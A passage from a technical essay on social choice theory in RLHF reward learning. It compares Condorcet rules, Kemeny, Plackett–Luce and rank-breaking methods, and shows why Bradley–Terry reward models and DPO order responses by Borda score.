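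*Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest. It keeps each majority unless that would complete a cycle with those it has already kept. For the lock-picking profile, it keeps A over C, then B over A and B over C, which again gives the order B, A, C. In the nine-annotator cycle, it keeps B over C and A over B, then drops C over A.

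With three responses, maximin, Kemeny and ranked pairs always elect the same response, apart from ties, because each of them discards the narrowest majority in a cycle. With four they can disagree. Here are fifteen annotators:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, d, c, b |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 5 | d, b, c, a |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

From widest to narrowest, the majorities are b over c (12–3), d over b and d over c (11–4 each), a over d (10–5), and b over a and c over a (9–6 each). Ranked pairs keeps the first four and drops the last two. Kemeny prefers to overrule a single margin of 5 rather than two margins of 3, and so elects d:

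| Rule | Uses the size of majorities | Lock-picking profile | Fifteen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | No | B, A, C | b and d tie for first |
| Maximin | Yes | B, A, C | a, d, b, c |
| Kemeny | Yes | B, A, C | d, b, c, a |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | B, A, C | a, d, b, c |

Copeland uses only the direction of each majority, so a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win. The other three rules also use the sizes, but for Kemeny and ranked pairs the sizes matter only when there are cycles or ties. Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs all satisfy *pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, they return that ranking. Maximin may not. For example, if three annotators rank abc and two rank cab, the majorities agree with abc, but maximin returns acb because no annotator ranks b above a.

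The result is still not robust when votes are close. If one of the three annotators who ranked B first moved A above B, A would become the Condorcet winner and all four rules would elect it.

Maximin also needs more data than Borda. Bentert and Skowron studied how well one can approximate a rule when each voter ranks only a small random subset of candidates. One can approximate Borda fairly well even if each voter ranks just two, but good guarantees for maximin require larger subsets. This makes sense because Borda averages over many contests, while one badly estimated contest can decide a maximin score.

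### Computing Kemeny in practice

Given the pairwise table, Copeland and maximin need about m² steps for m responses, and ranked pairs needs about m³. Kemeny's rule has m! orders to compare. Nine responses have only 362,880 orders, so checking them all is practical for the handful of answers that annotators rank for one prompt. Sixteen candidates have about 2 × 10¹³, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

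Many instances are easier to solve than the worst case. If every member of some group beats every outsider in a majority contest, Kemeny ranks the whole group on top. Otherwise some outsider would stand directly above a member, and swapping the two would make the ranking agree with more pairwise votes. Each such group can therefore be searched separately, and integer programming solvers can often find the best order within it.

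For larger problems there are approximations. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each candidate a rating r and minimize

$$\sum \frac{1}{1+\exp\left((r(a)-r(b))/\tau\right)}$$

with one term for every vote for a over b. As the temperature τ shrinks, each term approaches 0 if the ratings agree with the vote and 1 if they don't, so the sum approaches the number of disagreements that Kemeny minimizes.

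The Bradley–Terry loss uses the same votes but penalizes mistakes differently. When the option that lost a vote scores 10 higher than the one that won, that vote adds about 10 to the Bradley–Terry loss but at most 1 to the soft Condorcet loss. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the effect with a profile that matches the lock-picking one if B and C are swapped. The chess rating system Elo fits the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. With the lock-picking labels, Elo ranks A first, while the soft Condorcet method returns B, A, C.

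If there is a Condorcet winner, the best ratings within any fixed range give that winner the highest value allowed. The winner has a majority in every contest, so raising its rating always reduces the loss on votes for it by more than it increases the loss on votes against it.

The loss isn't convex, however, so gradient descent may stop short of the best solution. Lanctot and colleagues tried it on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, an archive of real elections, sports results and other rankings, and grouped the results by number of candidates. In the groups with up to 500 candidates, the Condorcet winner came first in 92% to 100% of the profiles that had one. With more than 500 candidates, it came first in only 56%. For profiles small enough to compute an exact Kemeny ranking (ten candidates or fewer), the method ordered at most 4.3% of candidate pairs differently from that ranking, on average,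 in each size group.

### The price: reinforcement and participation

Every positional rule satisfies reinforcement and participation, but Condorcet methods violate reinforcement when there are three or more responses, and participation when there are four or more responses and enough annotators.

The lock-picking profile is enough to show the conflict with reinforcement. Its five annotators have B as their Condorcet winner. Now add six more, two each ranking ABC, BCA and CAB. These six form a symmetrical cycle, so on their own they produce a three-way tie. B is the only response that both groups elect, and reinforcement requires the eleven together to elect B. But in the combined data A beats B by 6–5 and C by 7–4, so a Condorcet method must elect A. (Borda elects A both before and after, since the six give every response the same number of points.)

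Kemeny's rule still satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings. This example doesn't contradict that, because the six newcomers' best Kemeny rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, while the first group's is BAC, so the two groups have no ranking in common. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's is the only neutral rule that combines this property with a Condorcet condition. A developer who merges two datasets with the same Kemeny ranking can therefore keep that ranking, but if the datasets agree only on the best response, the merged data may favor another.

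Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters, no Condorcet method that always picks a single winner satisfies participation. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later used a computer search to lower the number to 12 voters, and showed that with four candidates and 11 voters, such a method can still satisfy participation. With three candidates, maximin with a suitable tie-break satisfies participation.

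The fifteen annotators above illustrate the problem. Maximin and ranked pairs both elect a. If four more annotators join who all rank c, a, b, d, both rules elect b instead. The four newcomers prefer a to b, so they would have got a better result by not taking part.

To see that every Condorcet method violates participation for some rankings, suppose x beats y by a wider margin than any response beats x. Then a Condorcet method that satisfies participation can't elect y. If it did, we could add annotators who rank y first and x second, one more of them than the margin of x's worst defeat. Participation would keep y the winner, because y is the new annotators' favorite. But x would now beat every response other than y. It would also still beat y, because with an odd number of original annotators, all the original margins are odd and unequal ones differ by at least two. A Condorcet method would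 therefore have to elect x, which is a contradiction.

Among the original fifteen, this test excludes everything except a:

- a beats d by 5 and never loses by more than 3, so d can't win.
- d beats both b and c by 7 and never loses by more than 5, so neither of them can win.

After the four newcomers join, participation requires a winner they like at least as much as a, so the winner must be a or c. But c now beats a by 7 and never loses by more than 5, which excludes a. Similarly, b beats c by 5 and never loses by more than 3, which excludes c and leaves no possible winner.

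Adding rankings to the training data can therefore move the result away from what those rankings favor. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with real annotations.

### Ranking AI systems by vote

AI researchers have also used voting rules to rank whole systems. Each vote is either a ranking of the systems by their scores on one benchmark task or a human comparison of two systems. This avoids averaging scores that are on different scales. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared up to nine rules on such data, including Borda, plurality, approval of the top k, Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs and an iterated form of maximal lotteries, which choose winners by probability.

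| Data | Condorcet winner | Result under other rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 game-playing agents, 54 Atari games | Rainbow | All nine rules put it first |
| 25 language models, 8 AgentBench tasks | GPT-4 | All reported rules put it first |
| 7 prompts for summarizing text, 5 tasks | Prompt 6 | Borda elects prompt 3, plurality prompt 2 |
| Language models on 39 HELM test scenarios | code-davinci-002 | Borda, plurality and approval elect text-davinci-003 |

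A dominant candidate wins under almost any rule, but the ranking of a candidate with an uneven record can depend on the rule. With human players' scores added to the Atari data, humans came first by plurality, with the best score in 19 of 54 games, but only seventh of ten by Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs.

On HELM, code-davinci-002 beat every other model head to head but isn't in Borda's top ten. Missing results probably explain much of the difference in rank, because not every model had results for every scenario, and a model earns no Borda points where it has no result. Averaging over the contests that took place would be fairer to such a model than adding up points.

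Lanctot and colleagues also used 33,000 human votes on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. The Condorcet methods mostly reproduced the site's Elo ranking. The iterated lotteries found a cycle among three weaker models, but two of its three majorities had a margin of two votes, so the cycle may well be noise.

A harder test is to predict new results. The 2023 paper did this with 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Copeland predicted the order of players in unseen games better than Elo. The soft Condorcet paper a year later used slightly different splits of the same games, and there Copeland and Elo did equally well, each putting an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players per game in the wrong order. The soft Condorcet method averaged 8.10 wrong pairs, and a convex variant, which doesn't always put the Condorcet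 winner first, averaged 8.05. Random guessing would average 10.5, so these gains are modest.

The follow-ups don't produce a clear winner either. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods find the right ranking as results come in. On Atari data, the average error for the top three places was 0.019 for soft Condorcet, 0.028 for ranked pairs, 0.033 for Elo, 0.037 for Copeland and 0.242 for plain averaging of scores. However, these errors were measured against the Kemeny ranking of the same data, which favors methods that approximate Kemeny. On synthetic data with a known true ranking and little variation between tasks, plain averaging had the lowest error (0.003), and Elo (0.009) did better than soft Condorcet (0.012) and Copeland (0.018).

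Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods on 20 reasoning models, with 80 attempts at each question from four mathematics competitions. Agreement with the ranking by accuracy averaged 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, and between 19 and 34 methods matched it exactly, depending on the competition. Variants of maximin were among the methods that deviated most. They were also among the least stable with a single attempt per question, as expected of a rule that depends on one worst pairwise contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) likewise reports that, in a competition for cooperative AI agents, Elo, Copeland, ranked pairs and iterated maximal lotteries gave the same top three of six finalists.

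In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of patients, then ranked the patient profiles both by Kemeny's rule and by average win rate, which gives the Borda order. The two methods always agreed on first place but could differ further down. For Gemma-3-27B, the Kemeny ranking indicates that the model prioritizes a patient's drinking habits over age, while the win rates indicate the opposite.

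## What is lost when rankings are split into pairs

Kemeny's rule and average win rates both use only pairwise votes, so researchers can compare them on data that contain nothing else. Plurality, veto and Dowdall depend on the place each response holds in each ranking, which a table of pairwise shares doesn't record.

The pairwise table is much smaller than the profile. Three responses have six possible rankings, so describing a profile takes five independent shares, while the table has only three entries. With four responses, the profile takes 23 shares and the table has 6 entries.

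The lock-picking profile happens to be recoverable from its pairwise shares. All five annotators prefer A to C, which leaves only the rankings ABC, ACB and BAC. Three annotators prefer B to A, so three must have submitted BAC. Those three are also the only ones who prefer B to C, so nobody submitted ABC, and the other two must have submitted ACB. Most tables of pairwise shares don't determine the profile, and a rule that works from shares has to work on all of them.

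### Rules that need only pairwise shares

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a rule proportion-representable if the pairwise shares determine its result. It proves that Borda is the only positional scoring rule with this property, up to a rescaling of the points.

Two profiles with two annotators each are enough to show why. The table gives the totals under points (1, s, 0):

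| Rankings | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| bac, cab | 2s | 1 | 1 |
| abc, cba | 1 | 2s | 1 |

In both profiles every pairwise share is one half, so a procedure that receives only the shares must return the same result for both. Plurality returns different results because a has no first places in the first profile and one in the second, so a finishes last in the first and ties for the lead in the second. For any s below 1/2, b beats a in the first profile and loses to it in the second, and for any s above 1/2 the reverse happens. Only Borda (s = 1/2) gives the same result for both, a three-way tie.

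The same argument works for longer rankings if a, b and c occupy three consecutive places and the two annotators agree about everything else. It shows that the step from the first of these places to the second must equal the step from the second to the third. Applying it to every three consecutive places shows that all the steps are equal. Adding copies of the two annotators extends the proof to any even number of annotators.

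Copeland and maximin can still be computed after rankings are split into pairs, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also show, and so can Kemeny and ranked pairs. A developer can therefore train a model to predict P(a over b) and choose among Borda and these Condorcet methods afterwards, without collecting new judgments.

Splitting rankings into pairs also removes the information needed to check whether a response is socially acceptable, meaning that at least as many annotators place it in the top half as in the bottom half. If two annotators submit the rankings dbac and dcab, both place a in the bottom half, so a is not acceptable. If they instead submit dabc and dcba, only one places a in the bottom half, so a is acceptable, but the pairwise shares are the same in both cases.

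### How developers collect and split rankings

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper in this area, workers picked the best of four responses rather than ranking all four. When the researchers made such choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that shuffling these pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, because pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses, so a prompt with nine responses counted no more than a prompt with four.

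Other weightings are possible. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) divides each pair's weight by K−1, the number of pairs in which each of the K ranked responses appears. Each response then has equal weight, so a ranking of nine responses has a total weight of 4.5 and a ranking of four has 2.

Pairs are still the normal format. Lambert describes the grouped batch as typical practice, and the RewardBench 2 leaderboard has enough Bradley–Terry reward models that *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports only the ten best calibrated. The generative reward model in Nemotron-Cascade 2 also works on pairs.

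Some recent projects keep more of the ranking. *STAIF* (2026), a method for following complex instructions, compares one preferred response with several rejected ones at once. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalized models, analyzes participants' rankings both by top choice and by complete order. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits whole rankings of simulated robot behavior and points out that splitting them into pairs discards their joint structure.

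### Regression on position points

A developer who wants plurality or Dowdall can train on the places directly. Replace each annotator's ranking with the points w for each place, then fit the reward by squared loss:

$$L(r)=\sum_i\sum_x\left(r(x)-w_{\mathrm{pos}_i(x)}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero shows that r(x) is the average of the points x received. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same for regression on utilities, where the fit converges to the mean utility over annotators. If r is flexible enough, any score vector can be a training target. On the lock-picking profile, plurality points give A, B and C rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, while Borda points (1, 1/2, 0) reproduce the average pairwise shares of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

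Because the points are now rewards, their scale affects the trained policy, though not the order of the responses.

The result also depends on the slate, the set of responses that an annotator ranks together. Suppose there are m responses and each annotator ranks a random slate of ℓ of them, with α_i points for place i within the slate. Bentert and Skowron show that a response in place p of an annotator's full ranking then receives, on average,

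$$\lambda(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\alpha_i\,\frac{\binom{m-p}{\ell-i}\binom{p-1}{i-1}}{\binom{m-1}{\ell-1}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the response comes i-th in its slate. Its numerator counts the ways to fill the slate with ℓ−i responses from below p and i−1 from above. With five responses and one point for the best response in each slate, the formula gives these average points:

| Slate size | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
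|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking annotators to "pick the best one" amounts to Borda when they see two responses at a time and to plurality when they see all five. Assigning points differently within the slate gives other rules, but the slate size ℓ limits which ones. The formula is a polynomial in p of degree at most ℓ−1, so slates of two allow only equal steps between adjacent ranks, slates of three also allow a quadratic curve, and exact plurality over five responses requires slates of five.

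All this assumes random slates. Suppose annotators only see A next to C and B next to D, where D is a better-worded refusal that all five prefer to B. If the better response in each pair gets one point, A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, although three of the five prefer B to A. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same records would leave the gap between A and B undetermined. With a few comparisons linking the two slates, the fit could account for the strength of each opponent, but average points still would not. The best response in a weak slate gets as many points as the best in a strong one, so the problem can arise whenever a developer pools slates from an early version of a model with slates from a later one.

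### The Plackett–Luce likelihood

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the remainder, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\exp r(y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(y_j)}$$

With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that the ranking model is equivalent to the annotator adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the results.

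To fit the rewards, take the logarithm of the likelihood and differentiate with respect to r(x). Each stage at which an annotator picks x contributes 1. Each stage at which x is still available, picked or not, subtracts the model's probability of picking it. At the optimum these cancel:

$$\#\{i: x\text{ is not last}\}=\sum_i\sum_{k}\frac{\exp r(x)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(y^i_j)}$$

Here y^i_j is the response in place j of annotator i's ranking, and k runs over the stages at which x is still available. The left side is the number of times annotators picked x, since they pick every response except the last. The right side is the expected number under the model.

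For the lock-picking profile, write v for exp(r), scaled so that the three values add up to 1. A is never last, it is available at the first stage in all five rankings, and it competes with C alone in the three that start with B. Its condition is therefore

$$5 = 5v_A+\frac{3v_A}{v_A+v_C}$$

Solving this together with the conditions for B and C gives v = 0.53 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.15 for C. A's reward is 0.49 higher than B's. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the fifteen pairs also puts A first, but with a lead of 0.31.

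The agreement with Borda on this profile doesn't make Plackett–Luce a positional rule. With three responses, suppose that a and b end up with equal rewards and that each has a share t of the total v. Subtracting their two conditions leaves

$$(F_a-F_b)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=L_a-L_b$$

where F counts first places and L counts last places. A positional rule with points (1, s, 0) ties a and b when (1−s)(F_a−F_b) = s(L_a−L_b). The two conditions coincide when s = 1−t. So the value of second place, in the contest between a and b, depends on how good c is. It is close to 1/2 when c is very weak, 2/3 when all three are level, and close to 1 when c is far ahead.

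Two small profiles confirm that no fixed s reproduces the fit:

| Rankings | Fitted v for a, b, c | Order of a and b | Positional rules that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × abc, 2 × bca | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | a above b | s below 3/5 |
| 2 × acb, 3 × cba | 0.14, 0.18, 0.68 | b above a | s above 2/3 |

When a and b are tied for first, t lies between 1/3 and 1/2, so s lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Plackett–Luce therefore stays fairly close to Borda when picking a winner from three responses, but somewhat favors responses that few people rank last.

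A Plackett–Luce model fit to full rankings uses information that pairs lack. When the annotators' rankings are bac and cab, the fitted values are v = 0.41 for a and 0.29 for each of b and c. When the rankings are abc and cba, they are 0.41 for b and 0.29 for each of a and c. A Bradley–Terry model fit to the pairs gives all three alternatives equal values in both cases.

A method that uses only the top choice, as *STAIF* does, keeps only the first factor of the product. If many annotators judge the same slate, the fitted probabilities equal each option's share of first places, so the rewards rank the options as plurality voting would. On the lock-picking profile, B would come first, with a fitted probability of 0.6.

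Which method is better depends on why annotators disagree. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) assumes that one true reward generates every ranking through the Plackett–Luce model. Under that assumption, estimates from the full likelihood and from split pairs both converge to the true reward, and the full likelihood has the smaller error with enough data. For limited data, the paper's guarantee is worse for the full likelihood by a factor that grows with K, but the paper attributes this to a loose proof. If annotators hold different values, the two methods converge to different compromises between those values, so they differ in more than precision.

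### Which pairs can be extracted without bias

Developers don't always keep every pair from a ranking. Some match the top response with one random lower response, and others may keep only the best and the worst. Researchers who study *rank breaking* try to determine which ways of choosing pairs are consistent, meaning that the estimated rewards approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows.

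The answer depends on how often x beats z among the extracted pairs. Suppose Plackett–Luce holds, with exp(r) equal to 4 for x, 2 for y and 1 for z, so the true odds of x over z are 4 to 1. The last column shows which response a Bradley–Terry fit puts first when the same extraction is applied to the lock-picking profile:

| Pairs extracted | Odds of x over z | First on the lock-picking profile |
|---|---|---|
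| All pairs | 4 | A |
| First place over each lower place | 4 | B |
| Neighboring places only | 2.75 | B |
| First place over last place | 8 | A |
| Each higher place over last place | 5.8 | A |

Keeping only neighboring pairs understates the gap because it leaves out the rankings where x is first and z last, which are much more common than the reverse. Keeping only first and last places overstates the gap because x and z are then compared only in those rankings and their reverse.

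In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved that extracting all pairs, or every pair that involves one of the top k places, is consistent under Plackett–Luce. Extracting just the neighboring pairs is consistent only if all the responses are equally good. The general condition, which Khetan and Oh restate, is that an extraction that compares a place with any lower place must compare it with all lower places. This condition works because each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking is a choice from everything that remains, and the odds of choosing x over z at that stage are always exp(r(x)) to exp(r(z)).

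Pairing the top response with one random lower response also passes, since every lower response is equally likely to be chosen. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) compares this with keeping all K−1 pairs that include the top response. Keeping them all should give a smaller error because it uses more of each judgment.

Incomplete rankings need more care. In an example from Khetan and Oh, an annotator's judgments put a first, then b, c and d, then e, then f, and settle only some of the order among b, c and d. These judgments yield up to 13 pairs, but using them all with equal weight leaves an error that doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. Only six are safe to use: a over each of the other five, and e over f. Khetan and Oh call a and e separators, because every other response is known to be either above or below them. If an annotator gives two responses a thumbs-up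 and two a thumbs-down, there is no separator, so no pair is safe.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their method on synthetic Plackett–Luce rankings of ten items. Using all pairs from each ranking gave about the same squared error as the full likelihood and ran much faster, while using only neighboring pairs did worse. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the full likelihood converged fastest. However, they took the "true" rewards for the sushi test from a Plackett–Luce fit to all 5,000 rankings, which favors the full likelihood. They also suspect that the model fits the sushi data poorly.

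Other kinds of noise change which extractions are consistent, a question studied in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014). Recovering only the order of the responses is easier. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) assumes that each response's utility is perturbed by independent noise from the same log-concave distribution, such as a normal or logistic distribution. The better of two responses then wins more than half of their comparisons, so the order can be recovered from all the pairs in complete rankings, even when the noise distribution is unknown. Recovering it takes more data when judgments give only the winner, especially if some responses almost never win.

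All these guarantees assume a single set of true utilities. In the table, extracting all pairs and extracting only the pairs that include the top choice are both consistent under Plackett–Luce, but they put different responses first on the lock-picking profile. Adding more annotators with the same split of opinion would not make the two methods agree.

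## Why Bradley–Terry reward learning ranks by Borda score

A Bradley–Terry fit to all fifteen pairs in the lock-picking profile puts A first, as Borda does. Standard reward learning with this model orders responses by Borda score for every profile, whether or not the developers intend it, as long as annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often and nothing restricts the fitted scores.

### The theorem and its conditions

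Fix one prompt and a finite set of responses. Halpern and colleagues give the result for an idealized setting:

- Annotators compare every pair of responses.
- The developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from one distribution D.
- There is unlimited data, so the recorded shares equal those in the whole population of annotators.
- Each response has its own score, which training can change without affecting any other.

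The Borda score of a response y is then the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random draw from D:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\text{ over }z)$$

Here a response counts as half a win against itself. If all responses are equally likely under D, the Borda score ranks them in the same order as the average pairwise share. By the theorem, if finite rewards r minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

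The theorem holds even when annotators don't choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They can hold opposite values, and their majority preferences can form a cycle.

### The proof

Write σ(t) for 1/(1+exp(−t)), so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(y)−r(z)) for y over z. The derivative of one pair's loss with respect to r(y) turns out to be very simple: it is the predicted share minus the recorded share. Adding up over all the partners of y, each weighted by how often the pair occurs, and setting the total to zero gives

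$$D(y)\sum_z D(z)\left[\sigma\left(r(y)-r(z)\right)-P(y\text{ over }z)\right]=0$$

The factor D(y) cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\left(r(y)-r(z)\right)=\text{Borda}(y)$$

So at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its recorded one, though the predictions for individual pairs can still be badly wrong.

A response with reward t has a predicted win rate of f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t−r(z)). This function is the same for every response and increases with t. Since f(r(y)) = Borda(y), a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

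Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version with L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)Σr(y)² to keep the rewards small. They assume that all pairs are equally likely. With the penalty, the function f gains a term proportional to t and still increases, so the order is again the Borda order. The inequality signs in the last line of their printed proof are backwards, but the argument works once they are reversed. If D favored some responses, the cancellation would fail unless the penalty also weighted each response by D.

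Regularization also guarantees that the loss has a unique, finite minimum. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) explain in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that without regularization, a finite minimum requires a chain of wins in each direction between any two responses that comparisons connect. In the lock-picking profile, C never beats A, but C beats B twice and B beats A three times, so the rewards are finite. If all five annotators had ranked C last, unregularized training could always reduce the loss by lowering C's reward further.

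### The rewards for the lock-picking profile

The average pairwise shares are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. With C's reward fixed at 0, the rewards that reproduce these averages are about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B. They give the following predictions:

| Pair | Annotators' share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| A over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |

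The model predicts that A beats B about 58% of the time, although 60% of the annotators prefer B. It overestimates A's win rate against B by 0.18 and underestimates A's unanimous win over C by the same amount. All three errors have this size because, with three equally weighted pairs, A's two errors must cancel, and so must B's and C's.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same profile in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colors in place of responses, to argue that RLHF can go against a clear majority. They also point out that the third option decides the outcome. If annotators compare only A and B, B's reward is 0.41 higher. Adding C, which everyone ranks below A, puts A ahead by 0.31.

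The ranking even depends on how often C appears. If D is the distribution of a model's own samples, A has the higher Borda score only when C makes up more than a fifth of them. If the model learned to produce the clumsy explanation less often than that, the refusal would move into first place, even though no annotator had changed their mind. I find this more troubling than the disagreement with the majority, because one can defend ranking A first, but it is hard to defend a ranking that depends on how often the model writes badly.

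The theorem also applies to the shares in a finite dataset, if every pair has the same number of comparisons. Unlimited data only ensures that those shares match the population's. Suppose a developer samples annotators at random from a large population whose rankings split in the same proportions as those of these five annotators. With 20 comparisons per pair, the fit puts B above A nearly 20% of the time. With 100 per pair, this happens about 3% of the time.

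Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this prediction on synthetic data, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the alternatives. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upward, it was either zero or twice the number, with equal chances, depending on a variable that was not included in the reward model's input. The Borda score rises steadily to about 0.9 as the alternatives approach 0.8, then falls to around 0.5. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

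### From chess tournaments to reward learning

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Zermelo's 1929 paper already contains the condition that predicted wins equal actual wins.

The condition also provides a way to compute the rewards. Write v for exp(r) and n(y,z) for the number of comparisons between y and z. Rearranging gives

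$$v(y)=\frac{\text{wins of }y}{\sum_{z\neq y} n(y,z)/\left(v(y)+v(z)\right)}$$

Each step puts the current values into the right side and takes the result as the new values. If every value starts at 1, the first step on the lock-picking profile gives 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, exactly twice the average pairwise shares. Further steps change the ratios to about 4.7 : 3.5 : 1 but keep the order. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents a faster iteration and proves that it converges to the same solution as Zermelo's.

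Halpern and colleagues trace the condition through Lester Ford (1957), Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983). All three, like Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the pairwise probabilities. Under that assumption, the response with the higher true reward wins a majority against the other, so Borda and the majority agree on every pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the form above.

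In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the theorem for reward learning. They call anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. This includes the annotator's identity and the criterion they were applying, since developers sometimes mix comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. A reward learned from such a mix orders responses by their average win rate over both criteria, with each criterion weighted by its share of the comparisons.

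Some systems had already used Borda explicitly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe one for a food rescue organization, in which researchers fitted a separate model to each stakeholder's comparisons and then combined the predictions with Borda. A kidney exchange project instead pooled many people's comparisons of patients and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model. The theorem implies that if the comparisons were balanced, the project's ranking of patients was also a Borda ranking.

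### The effect on the trained policy

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/β). This factor rises with the reward, so it is largest for the responses with the highest Borda scores.

The responses with the highest *final* probability may be different ones. Suppose the reference model usually refuses to explain lock-picking, and apply the rewards 1.55, 1.24 and 0:

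| Response | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear explanation) | 10% | 16% | 78% |
| B (refusal) | 60% | 73% | 22% |
| C (clumsy explanation) | 30% | 11% | under 1% |

At β = 1, A grows by a factor of 1.65 and B by 1.22, but the model still refuses most of the time. The Borda winner becomes dominant only when the penalty is weak. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that this limits their criticism, but reply that a strong penalty leaves the model halfway between the Borda winner and an unaligned reference model. That seems right to me, and it means that a model's most common answer is a poor guide to how its reward model handled disagreement.

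If the comparisons are between samples from the reference model, then D is the reference model's distribution, and the Borda score of y is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a response sampled from the model as it was before this stage of training.

When the annotators' preferences form a symmetrical cycle, each response has an average share of one half, so the rewards are equal and the best policy is the reference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that in practice, randomness in training would give one response a slightly higher reward, biasing the model toward it for no good reason.

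### Direct preference optimization

The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Write Z for the total by which the best policy's formula divides so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, and solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

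The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the unknown term β log Z cancels. DPO puts the remaining expression into the loss in place of the reward and trains the policy directly:

$$\sum\log\left(1+\exp\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)\right)$$

The DPO loss has one term for every record in which an annotator preferred a to b. If the policy can give the responses any probabilities, the rewards it implies can take any values, up to a shared constant, so the theorem applies to them. At the minimum, ranking responses by how much their probability has grown gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. On the lock-picking profile, DPO gives the same percentages as the table above.

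D is the distribution that produced the dataset. DPO often uses a fixed set of comparisons, perhaps between responses from other models, so its Borda scores can measure how often a response beats ones that the model in training would rarely produce.

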